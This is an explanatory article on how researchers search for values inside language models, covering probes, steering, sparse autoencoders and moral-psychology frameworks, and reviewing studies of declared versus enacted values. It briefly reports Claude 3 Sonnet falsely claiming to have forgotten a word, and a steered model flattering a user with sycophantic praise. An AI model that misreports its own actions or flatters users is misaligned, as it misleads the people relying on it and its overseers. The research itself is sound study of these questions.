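# Human moral categories versus model-native concepts in the search for a language model's values

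## What are the two ways of looking for values inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to act as an assistant that answers questions, gives advice and declines some requests. Much of what these assistants do would count as a value judgement if a person did it, so researchers have begun to ask what, if anything, the models value. Asking the model settles little, because a network trained on millions of human arguments about right and wrong can produce a fitting answer to almost any moral question. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers cannot tell a stable moral organisation from "moral mimicry" by looking at output alone. Researchers therefore study the computation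 inside the model.

In a top-down search, a researcher names and labels a concept before looking for it in the model. To investigate whether a model cares about fairness, for example, the researcher could collect a few hundred sentences about cheating, queue-jumping and unequal pay, pair them with similar sentences unrelated to fairness, and train a detector to tell the two sets apart using only the model's internal numbers. If the detector also works on new sentences, those numbers carry information about fairness.

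The other way is unsupervised discovery, which starts without a chosen category such as "fairness". The researcher runs an algorithm to find groupings in the internal numbers the model produces as it processes a large amount of ordinary text, then reads examples from each grouping to work out what they share and labels it. One grouping may match fairness, or fairness may be split among groupings for complaints about refunds, reports of racial discrimination and arguments over referees, with no single grouping that covers all of it.

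### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below and produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines small models, including OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation.

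Those numbers usually don't correspond one-to-one with concepts such as fairness. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. Researchers therefore look for these combinations, which they call directions.

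In a simplified example, each of a model's activations has only two numbers, so it is a point on graph paper. A direction is then an arrow of length one that starts at the origin. Suppose the arrow for fairness ends at (0.6, 0.8), and a sentence about a rigged exam gives the activation (3, 4). To find how far this activation lies along the fairness arrow, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A sentence about the weather gives (4, −3), and the same calculation gives 0. Both points are equally far from the origin, but only the exam sentence registers as being about fairness.

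Cosine similarity uses the same sum to measure how closely two arrows point the same way. If the arrow for honesty ends at (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with fairness is 0.96, so the two point in nearly the same direction. An arrow at right angles to fairness, such as (0.8, −0.6), scores 0, meaning the two are unrelated. An arrow pointing the opposite way from fairness scores −1. Reblitz-Richardson uses this scale to compare six moral directions. An average near 1 would mean that the model had one general moral detector instead of six distinct ones, and an average near 0 would mean that the six were unrelated.

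Two arrows drawn at random on graph paper often have a sizeable cosine similarity, but in a space of 2,048 dimensions the similarity between two random directions typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02. A similarity of 0.25, which would look negligible on paper, is therefore far beyond chance in a real model. Even so, two moral directions could overlap merely because both separate emotional sentences from unemotional ones.

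### Probes, steering, clustering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a labelled property from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to classify the property as present or absent. The weights, scaled to length one, are a direction. When a probe succeeds, the property is decodable, whether or not the model uses it.

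Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output. The researcher adds the direction to the model's activations while the model is writing and compares the result with what the model writes normally. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using a direction they had linked to sycophantic praise. When a user claimed to have just invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unaltered model replied that the saying was old, while the steered model called it a brilliant expression of wisdom.

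Clustering sorts activations, or whole texts, into groups by similarity. It needs no labels, but the groups it produces have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the members of each group and decide what it is about.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild each of the language model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a feature, has its own pattern of activity across texts. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

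Probes belong to top-down search, and clustering and sparse autoencoders to unsupervised discovery. Steering works with a direction from either.

### Where the human categories come from

A top-down search needs a list of things to search for, and researchers have mostly taken theirs from three places.

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) comes from psychology. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 after reading across anthropology and evolutionary biology for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world. They compared these concerns to taste receptors: cuisines differ enormously, yet all of them have to please the same few receptors. Their candidates were

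- care, which responds to suffering and need;
- fairness, which responds to cheating and to broken reciprocity;
- loyalty, which responds to betrayal of the group;
- authority, which concerns rank, leadership and respect for tradition;
- sanctity, which grew out of disgust and concerns purity and degradation.

Haidt later suggested a sixth foundation, liberty, which concerns the resentment of domination. The theory classes care and fairness as individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations, because they hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson adds liberty to the individualizing group, so each group has three. Yu and colleagues use the older list of five.

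The theory's founders, Graham, Haidt and colleagues, wrote in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013) that they did not know how many foundations there are and that their list would probably change in the coming years. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to contribution).

Schwartz value theory, also from psychology, covers more than morality. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. The ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Power is next to achievement because personal success tends to bring authority over others. Both are opposite benevolence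 (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone). On a second axis, self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement from samples in 67 nations. He treats the circle as a continuum, so the number of values matters less than the circle itself. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

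The remaining list comes from moral philosophy. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Justice covers impartiality (treating like cases alike) and desert (giving people what they deserve). Deontology covers duties, with examples about whether an excuse justifies setting aside a request or whether a task belongs to someone's role. The virtue ethics examples are about which character trait an action displays, such as politeness when someone holds a lift door for a running stranger. Utilitarianism, the view that well-being is what ultimately matters, is represented by pairs of events to rank by pleasantness. The commonsense morality examples are only about whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues included several theories because they thought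 using only one would be simplistic and arbitrary. They also discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed, and their annotators came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so the labels reflect what is uncontroversial among English speakers there.

The researcher with the fairness question has to choose between lists that classify fairness differently. It was one basic category in Moral Foundations Theory until 2023 and is now two. In ETHICS it falls under justice, alongside desert. Schwartz's list has no fairness value; the closest is universalism, which also includes tolerance and the protection of nature. Detectors built from these lists would learn from different sentences and could settle on different directions, and all of the detectors might work.

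### How the approaches got their labels

The words "top-down" and "bottom-up" first distinguished approaches by the size of the unit they study, not by who names the concepts. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) borrowed them from a debate about how to explain the brain. One school explains thought through individual neurons and the connections between them, and another through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper used "bottom-up" for attempts to explain language models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, and "top-down" for its own study of whole activations.

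Zou and colleagues' procedure used few labels. It showed the model a set of texts, asked it to consider the amount of some concept in each, and took the main axis along which the resulting activations differed. They described this as unsupervised, which was accurate in that nobody marked which texts had more of the concept. But the prompt named the concept, so a researcher who wanted a fairness direction had to ask about fairness. The search was therefore top-down in the sense that the category came from the researcher. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise describes the field as finding high-level concepts by feeding a network contrasting pairs of inputs.

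Bricken and colleagues proposed dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, in the same month as the paper by Zou and colleagues. They meant it to fix the problem of units that respond to unrelated things. About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues compared it with probes and emphasized that it can also find concepts nobody thought to look for. They argued that a probe needs a new dataset for every concept, while one expensive training run yields millions of features, some of which no researcher would have predicted. For example, when asked to "forget" a word, Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have done so, and a feature for internal conflict, which nobody had been looking for, was active just before the reply.

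They also cited a dispute over Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues had looked inside the network for directions that recorded where the black and white pieces stood, and found none. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions that recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black piece changed category every turn. It was reasonable to assume that the network sorted pieces by color, but the assumption was wrong. Templeton and colleagues remark that dictionary learning would not have required that assumption. That may be true, but in this case a person resolved the dispute by making a better guess.

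By 2026 the labels had changed to match this newer concern. Yu and colleagues use "top-down" for methods that start from predefined concepts and "bottom-up" for sparse autoencoders, and they run both on the same models. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues apply both terms to the values that people and language models express in texts.

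### Results that a method guarantees

A pollster believes that voters care about exactly five issues and writes a questionnaire that offers only those five. Every voter's main concern then turns out to be one of the five, which the pollster could have predicted before sending out the forms. This is confirmation by construction, a result that the method would have produced whether or not the hypothesis was true.

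Real polls are rarely so closed, but offering a list still affects the answers. After the 2008 presidential election in the United States, the Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those who saw a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. In a similar Pew experiment in 2004, 27% of the voters who saw a list picked "moral values", more than picked any other option, according to the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2004). Voters could have picked it for different reasons, such as opposition to abortion or dislike of a candidate's lies.

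Starting from a fixed list of human moral categories can still teach researchers something about a model. A researcher who trains six probes, one for each moral foundation, will get six directions whatever the model is like, because every probe yields one. Getting six directions therefore doesn't show that the model has six moral foundations. But the angles between the directions and each probe's accuracy on new sentences can be informative, because the method doesn't fix them in advance.

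Some tests fall between the two approaches. To check whether his list of ten values was complete, Schwartz had researchers in 18 countries add survey items for anything important in their culture that seemed to be missing. The analysts assigned each new item to one of the ten values beforehand. They found that the items correlated with those values as expected, and reported no eleventh value. The test had some force because the correlations could have failed to appear, but it was better suited to showing that new items fit the old categories than to finding a category nobody had named. Schwartz concedes that no test of completeness can be definitive.

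Unsupervised discovery starts without labels, but researchers' assumptions can still shape its results. Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the researcher asks for, and people tend to give the groups familiar names, such as "fairness". The method is supposed to find model-native value concepts, which are categories that organise the model's own representations or choices, whether or not a human theory has a name for them. A top-down search instead looks for concepts that people already understand and can check. Which kind of concept is more useful for learning what a model values?

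## What would it take for a model to value something?

Top-down search and unsupervised discovery both find concepts, but a model can have a concept of something without valuing it. Imagine a language model that screens forum messages for cruelty. It classifies them perfectly, even when the cruelty is polite, such as inviting a whole class to a birthday party except for one child. But the model is indifferent to cruelty. When it has to choose between a cruel way of doing a job and a kind way that works equally well, it picks each about half the time.

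Researchers who studied a model like this might make any of four claims about it:

- cruelty is decodable from its activations;
- it uses this information in computing its output;
- the information moves its choices in a consistent direction, towards cruelty or away from it;
- the information does so across contexts and roles.

Decodability is the easiest to establish. A linear probe would separate cruel messages from harmless ones almost perfectly. But a probe can also succeed by working out something that the model never computed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes made of small neural networks read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. But Othello-GPT might have stored only the list of moves, and a probe that had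 learned the rules could have reconstructed the board from that list. To find out, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the activations so that a square seemed to hold a piece of the other colour. Othello-GPT began to predict moves that fit the edited board, which showed that it was using the information.

The same kind of edit would work on the screener. If researchers pushed a harmless message's activation along the cruelty direction, the screener would label the message cruel. So the screener uses its information about cruelty, but it would pass this test even if the forum's owner used the labels to find and promote the cruellest messages.

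To learn whether cruelty matters to the model, researchers have to give it choices. Suppose it must send a rejected job applicant one of two equally short and clear letters, one civil and one humiliating. The screener would have no preference, while a kind model would tend to send the civil letter and a sadistic model would tend to send the humiliating one. Yet a cruelty probe could score perfectly on all three models.

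Suppose developers train the screener until it always sends the civil letter. It may have learned to avoid cruelty, or just to write civil letters to job applicants. Researchers could check by testing it as a debt collector, or as a programmer whose client wants software for harassing tenants. They would have to choose roles in which cruelty would harm someone. Writing a convincing villain for a novel harms nobody, so a model that does it well may still be averse to cruelty.

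### Concepts and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which studies the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which studies its attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards propositions. The cruelty probe leaves out these attitudes. A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, for example that it is hot outside, and a person can believe it, want it or suppose it for the sake of argument.

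Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough, because the same concepts can make up opposite propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. For example, a model may represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group, which could be a belief about discrimination or a goal to discriminate.

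Current methods do better with concepts than with attitudes. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries and a third to detect which name the model had tied to which country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition, such as "Greg lives in Italy". This extends probing from concepts to propositions, but the propositions were all facts that the model had just read. A probe for goals would be harder to train. Researchers can check in the text whether Greg lives in Italy, but to label examples of a model wanting something, they would already need to know what it wants. One way round this is to take the labels from the model's own choices.

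Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their features are often ambiguous in this respect. Chalmers discusses the sycophancy feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It could be a concept of sycophancy, a goal of being sycophantic, or a trait that the model has without having the concept, as is true of many people who flatter others. Amplifying the feature makes Claude more sycophantic, but we can't tell from this which of the three it is.

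Looking for values in activations is also difficult because a value can persist while it is inactive. People who value honesty still value it while asleep. Chalmers calls such attitudes dispositional and suggests that a neural network would hold them in its weights, the fixed numbers set by training, while its activations would hold only the attitudes active at the moment. A model averse to cruelty may show no sign of it while writing about tomatoes, so researchers have to put it in a situation where the aversion would matter. To choose that situation, they need some idea of what they are looking for, even if an algorithm then sorts the activations without labels.

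### What counts as wanting something?

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and so about what would show that a language model has one.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three tests of a good explanation: its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to derive. "The apple wanted to reach the ground" fails because our only evidence of when an apple wants to fall is that it falls. "She wanted coffee" does much better because it predicts that she will buy a cup, that she won't want a fifth, and that she may be back tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the physics of her atoms.

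Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could make a similar case for language models. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will answer that Lu reads French and holds office hours. A full explanation in terms of training data and weights would be correct but too unwieldy to use, while "the model believes that Lu is a French historian" predicts the answers easily. An interpretationist would accept behaviour alone as evidence, without needing to find a particular neuron or direction for the belief. Occasional inconsistency would be only weak evidence against a belief, since people also misspeak, but a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs. Saying that the screener "wants to prevent cruelty" wrongly predicts that it will send the civil letter.

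*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a measurement. Researchers ask a model many different questions about the same case and test whether one number, representing how strongly the model believes something, is enough to reconstruct all the answers. If the model's behaviour is incoherent, no single number can reconstruct them. The study is about belief, but researchers could test for a value in a similar way, by checking whether a single weight on avoiding cruelty predicts a model's choices across many unrelated decisions.

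Goldstein and Levinstein look beyond behaviour for internal representations and dispositions to act. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, they hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They consider the evidence for representation strong, partly because of experiments like the Othello edit, but they are much less sure about dispositions. In one study they cite, models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. An older ChatGPT model made more generous offers as the proposer after playing the responder, but GPT-4 didn't change its offers. Goldstein and Levinstein find such behaviour suggestive but not decisive, and they still call the data inconclusive in the version of their paper published in 2026.

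They worry most about instability, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They offer two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires, such as winning at chess or writing a good poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Both replies would preserve the idea that models have desires, but neither would help show that a model values kindness. If each conversation creates a separate agent, the value might vanish when the conversation ends. If the stable goal is to please the user, the model would be kind only for that reason and might be cruel for a user who enjoyed cruelty.

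Sceptics doubt that language models have any desires. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models as such have no autonomous goals. Lederman and Mahowald examine a related view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires. A library can be full of sermons against cruelty without being opposed to cruelty. Their main objection is that models can coin names. When they asked GPT-4 to describe a real historical figure under an invented name, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was recognisably Robespierre. The name couldn't have acquired that meaning from the training data, and the simplest explanation is that the model intended it to refer to him. They treat this as some evidence for intentions, but it is fairly weak evidence about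 values, since a system could mean something by a name and still be indifferent to cruelty.

*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) defends another sceptical position, that the helpful assistant is a fictional character the model generates. The assistant's dislike of cruelty would then be like one that a novelist gives to a detective. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) raises a narrower doubt about how much internal evidence can show. It reviews studies that look for states resembling pleasure and displeasure in language models. The studies found internal dimensions that respond to the sort of situation in which a person would feel good or bad, but the paper considers this a very weak requirement, which a desire or some other representation could also meet. Similarly, a direction that responds to cruelty may only record that cruelty is present.

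At the other extreme, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that models have an intrinsic value system, on the grounds that the values they express follow a measurable structure. This wouldn't persuade a bibliotechnist, who sees a language model as a kind of library, because a library's contents also have a measurable structure.

Researchers don't have to settle this dispute before they start. Chalmers points out that a thermostat in some sense has a goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, although nobody thinks it has a mind. He suggests defining "generalized" attitudes that can explain what a system does without requiring a mind or consciousness. In this sense, a model values kindness if it is disposed to bring about kind outcomes rather than cruel ones. A fictionalist could study that disposition too, because *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that talk of beliefs and desires helps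 people predict what models do.

### Declared and enacted values

The easiest way to learn about a model's dispositions would be to ask it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested whether models' answers match their choices. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, split equally among work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action to fit each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these 20 actions into five multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one request, a separated parent of a three-year-old complains that the father is taking the boy to play on his new girlfriend's bouncy castle, despite an agreement to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about the agreement, to focus on the boy's fun,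 or to remind the father of the family's traditions.

Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions. They also filled in a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate how well each of 40 short portraits describes them, so each model had a declared score and an enacted score for every value. Huang and colleagues also recruited 55 Americans to complete the questionnaire and a sample of the dilemmas, and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks.

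The correlation between declared and enacted values averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Each correlation compares only ten pairs of scores, so 0.32 is hard to distinguish from 0. The questionnaire was also less stable than the dilemmas, with scores varying by about 9% when the researchers reworded the prompts, compared with 2.5% on the dilemmas.

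The low correlation isn't enough to show that the models act against their values. Their choices in the dilemmas were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and the average model matched the average person at 0.99. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity between models to alignment training, but some options may just be better advice. Many sensible people would suggest a meeting about the agreement, whatever they value most. If so, the dilemmas partly measure which of Schwartz's values tend to produce sensible suggestions, and the correlation is low partly because the two tests measure different things.

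The people seemed far more varied, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, but some of that variation is noise. Each person answered about 107 dilemmas, enough to estimate how often they chose a given value to within about 15 percentage points. Most of the models answered 75,000 queries.

In a second experiment, the researchers told four models which value to look for, and the models picked the matching option 88.7% of the time on average. When the researchers asked them to answer as a person who strongly held the value, accuracy fell, most of all for Gemini, which lost 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. The drop may also reflect a difference between the tasks, since someone who strongly values achievement doesn't choose the ambitious option every time, and a good impression of that person wouldn't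 either. The high accuracy at identifying values is more informative, because it shows that these models, like the screener, can recognise a value whether or not they act on it.

### Values with and without an instruction

Developers can train a model to express a value or instruct it to, for instance with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The other study, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026), looked inside models to examine whether they do the same thing internally in both cases.

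The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer each one twice. The first time, the system prompt was empty, and they call any value expressed in the answer intrinsic. The second time, the system prompt assigned the model one of Schwartz's ten values, and they call the value expressed prompted. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers took the difference between the average activations of the two groups, which gave an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector. (A vector is an arrow like the directions described earlier, except that its length can vary.) Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5.

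The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value pointed partly the same way, so Han and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from each vector the part that lay along the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (3, 4) and the prompted vector is (5, 0), the overlap is (3, 0), and subtracting it from the intrinsic vector leaves (0, 4). They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with each version and measured how much its scores for the values rose on a questionnaire with a six-point scale and in free-form answers that GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The averages over ten values and five languages were as follows.

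| Vector added | Rise on questionnaire | Rise in free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept almost three-quarters. Something in the prompted vector but not the intrinsic one was therefore raising the scores. Han and colleagues found that the difference between the two vectors was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering with this common difference made models more obedient to instructions unrelated to Schwartz's values, so part of what looked like a value was compliance. In free-form answers, each vector kept about half its effect, so compliance may matter most when a model is answering a questionnaire.

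Steering with the intrinsic vectors produced more varied language than steering with the prompted ones. For achievement, the intrinsic vector produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals". The parts that the two kinds of vector shared roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, with similar values close together. This suggests that the shared parts represent what the values mean, but a model could learn those meanings from text without holding any of the values.

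"Intrinsic" is a strong word for what the study measured. If a student asks how to pass an exam, a good answer will express achievement because the question calls for it. Steering shows that adding a vector can change a model's answers, but not that the vector causes the answers the model normally gives. The result about prompting is more secure, and it matters for any search that names the concept in its prompt, as Zou and colleagues' procedure does. If researchers told the indifferent screener that it cared deeply about kindness, it might write kind letters, and the direction they extracted would partly measure how well it follows instructions.

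### A standard of evidence

To show that a model values avoiding cruelty, researchers should start by testing its choices in situations where no instruction mentions cruelty and avoiding it has a downside, such as a slower job or a disappointed user. The model should still tend to avoid cruelty when researchers reword the situation or reorder the options. Some of the users should prefer the cruel option, because otherwise a tendency to please users would produce the same results.

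Researchers should then link the choices to something inside the model. If they remove the information about cruelty from its activations, the tendency in its choices should weaken while its other abilities stay intact. Removing information is a better test than adding it, because a strong enough push along almost any direction will change what a model writes. An interpretationist could skip this step, but it helps rule out that the choices depend on something else, such as politeness.

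Finally, the lean should persist across roles and tasks in which the same harm is at stake. It needn't be perfectly consistent, since people's choices matched their declared values at only 0.41, and few would conclude that people have no values. A model that avoids cruelty in conversation but not when it writes software has a narrower value than one that avoids it in both, so researchers should say where they tested it. With only a successful probe, they can say that the model represents cruelty. If editing the activations also changes the output, they can add that the model uses that representation.

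## How are human moral categories looked for, and what has been found?

Researchers who look for human moral categories in a language model nearly all follow the same steps. They write labelled texts, record the model's activations, fit a direction, test it on new text and sometimes steer the model with it. But they make different choices within these steps, and those choices can affect the result as much as the model does.

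### From labelled texts to a direction

To find a fairness direction, researchers start with texts that involve fairness and texts that don't. The two sets should otherwise be alike, because a detector will pick up any difference between them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, ran into this problem with security, one of Schwartz's ten values. When they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without it, words such as "digital" and "financial" appeared often in the positive texts and rarely in the negative ones. A direction fitted to those texts would partly have represented technology and finance. So they had GPT-4o write the positive texts and then rewrite each one, keeping the scene and sentence structure but making the character act on the opposite value. After that, 17 of the 25 most frequent words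 appeared in both sets, up from 3.

Next, the researcher runs the model on every text and records the activations at each layer. Each layer produces one activation per token, so most studies reduce these to a single activation for the whole text. Yu and colleagues keep the last token's activation, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens.

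The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations in each set and subtract. If A is the set of fairness texts and B is the other set, the difference-in-means direction is

v = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

The double bars stand for length, so the division makes the arrow one unit long.

The alternative is to train a linear probe. For an activation h, the probe computes

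P(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w holds the probe's weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The sigmoid function converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until P(h) is close to 1 for the texts in A and close to 0 for the texts in B. The direction is v = w / ‖w‖.

The two methods can give different directions for the same texts. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and both average 2 points higher in the fairness texts. The difference in means weights them equally, so its direction is about (0.71, 0.71). But if the first number also depends on how emotional a text is, and therefore scatters twice as widely within each set, it separates the sets less reliably. A well-trained probe would then give the second number about four times the weight, and its direction would be about (0.24, 0.97).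 In the small model OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between the two kinds of direction for the same foundation.

Reblitz-Richardson also tried the method of Zou and colleagues, which finds the main axis along which pairs of texts differ. With only about 32 pairs per foundation, the method mostly failed. The axis captured 8% to 11% of the variation and classified texts poorly.

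To test a direction, the researcher computes a projection score for each new text,

s = v · h

and checks whether texts about fairness score higher than the others. The texts have to be new. Reblitz-Richardson trains each probe on 64 texts with 2,048 numbers each, and with that many numbers a probe could separate almost any 64 texts perfectly, even if someone had labelled them by tossing a coin.

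Steering adds the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the earlier graph-paper example, the fairness arrow ended at (0.6, 0.8), and a sentence about the weather had the activation (4, −3) and a score of 0. Steering with α = 1 moves that activation to (4.6, −2.2), which has a score of 1. Activations vary greatly in length from model to model, so Yu and colleagues set α as a fraction of the average length at that layer. The largest fraction they use is 0.2, the same as in this example, where α is 1 and the activation has length 5.

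Jin and colleagues calculate the smallest push that will do the job. They choose a target probability P₀ and solve for the α at which the probe reaches it:

α = (sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖

If the probe's output is already at the target, the researchers leave the activation unchanged. They also use a separate classifier as a gate, to steer only on prompts related to values. Without the gate, Llama-2-7b-chat's score on four multiple-choice exam subjects fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, where guessing would give about 25%. With the gate, it scored 45.5%. Steering strongly enough to change the values a model expresses can evidently also damage its performance on subjects such as astronomy, one of the four tested.

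### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues applied this procedure to seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and to the post-trained version of each. They used one-sentence scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a standard set in moral psychology, plus similar scenes that GPT-5-mini wrote and experts reviewed. Each of five foundations has a little over 200 scenes. In one care scene, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. In the contrast scenes, which have the same format, someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. This should keep a direction from merely representing misbehavior in general.

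The researchers computed directions by difference in means and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation. This is a demanding test because the posts are real arguments and look nothing like the scenes. For each base model and foundation, they measured the gap between the projection scores of the labelled posts and those of a baseline group, in units of the spread within the groups. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across all 35 combinations.

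Most of these gaps are small. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect, and in the typical base model a post about authority outscored a baseline post about 61% of the time. For loyalty, the hardest, the figure was 56%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers took these figures from the best layer for each combination, considering only layers where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference had the wrong sign at a third of the layers, on average. Some signal for every foundation therefore carries over from the scenes to Reddit, but the signal for loyalty is weak.

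The base models separate the foundations even though nobody has yet trained them to be helpful or decent, and they continue abuse as readily as a sermon. Post-training then changes the gaps in no consistent direction. At the layer that had worked best in the base model, the gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, while all five gaps shrank in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires a moral structure that the models already have. The gaps seem more likely to measure how distinctly a model represents the foundations than how much it values them. If they measured the latter, post-training would have made Qwen2.5-7B value all five foundations less.

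To test steering, the researchers pushed each model along each direction at strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and had it fill in a moral questionnaire with a five-point scale. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching score rose almost linearly with the strength of the push. The two exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained version of Qwen3-30B. The researchers again chose the layer, this time the one with the steepest acceptable response.

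The effect of steering can be linear but small. The slope for the base version of Mistral-7B was 0.13, so the strongest steering would raise a score by only about 0.03 points. The slope for the post-trained version was 2.62, which would raise it by about half a point. Post-training made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer and the Qwen models harder to steer.

Steering also affected answers outside the moral questionnaire. When Yu and colleagues steered models away from authority and towards care, scores on a Schwartz questionnaire moved as psychologists would predict in 76% of cases, with universalism and benevolence going up and tradition and conformity going down. In the base version of Mistral-7B, all these scores moved in the opposite direction. Answers to a single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. All of these results are questionnaire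 answers, which may not match how a model behaves.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) should be close to each other, as should the binding ones (loyalty, authority and sanctity). In an appendix, Yu and colleagues report that the models don't arrange them this way. For each pair of foundations, they contrasted the scenes for one with those for the other and measured how well the resulting direction separated the matching Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority were hard to separate in all 14 models. In 12 of the 14, sanctity was far from the other foundations, including loyalty and authority. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between loyalty and authority was 0.07, and the gap between sanctity and authority was 0.82. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Roughly, fairness, loyalty and authority form one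 group, while care and sanctity are each separate from it and from each other.

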